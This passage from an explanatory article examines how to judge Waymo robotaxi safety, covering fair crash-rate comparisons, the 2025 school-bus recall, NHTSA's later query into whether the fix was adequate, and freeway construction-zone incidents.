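A fair comparison must also use human drivers on the same kinds of road and in the same weather. Waymo's cars avoid some bad weather and have at times stayed off freeways, whereas national averages include both. Police records omit many minor crashes that a robotaxi's sensors would detect, so the two counts must use the same definition of a crash. Even a fair comparison measures the safety of the whole service, including its sensors, checkers, remote agents and operating limits, so it cannot show how safe the planner would be without them.

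Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to cause no crash. The school-bus incidents would not count at all.

### A software fix that needed checking

In October 2025, the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an evaluation of Waymo after media reports that one of its cars had driven around a stopped school bus. Waymo explained the behavior that December in the agency's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. This happened because the system had classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and needing to get out of the way.

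The feature that made cars clear the way already existed, but the problem appeared only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo does not attribute the fault to a learned planner, but the case shows that changing one component can make an existing rule in another unsafe. Testing only the new predictor's accuracy would therefore not have been enough. A checker that looked only for collisions would probably have missed the fault too, since no collisions occurred. It would have needed a separate rule requiring the car to stay stopped while the bus's signals were active.

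Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but reports of cars passing school buses continued. The Austin school district recorded another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The remote agent's mistake followed in January 2026, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case on 25 March.

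On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to the opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the school bus incidents identified in the earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will assess whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the fix failed and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

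The fix may have worked even if most of the incidents came after it. Suppose there were 8 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 12 in the 30 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen by 60%. The fleet's size and the number of buses it meets also change over time, so the useful measure is illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. To show that this rate is below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation.

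Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That may reflect an improvement, but a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation, and the period includes the summer holidays. A review of every recorded encounter with a stopped bus would provide stronger evidence and would separate repeats of the original fault from failures with other causes, such as the January case, where the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer.

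The same pattern has appeared on freeways. Waymo withdrew its cars from them in May 2026 after the cars entered construction zones. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to its report to NHTSA (2026). In November, California barred the cars from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones. Waymo then filed another recall, for driving in closed freeway lanes, and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).
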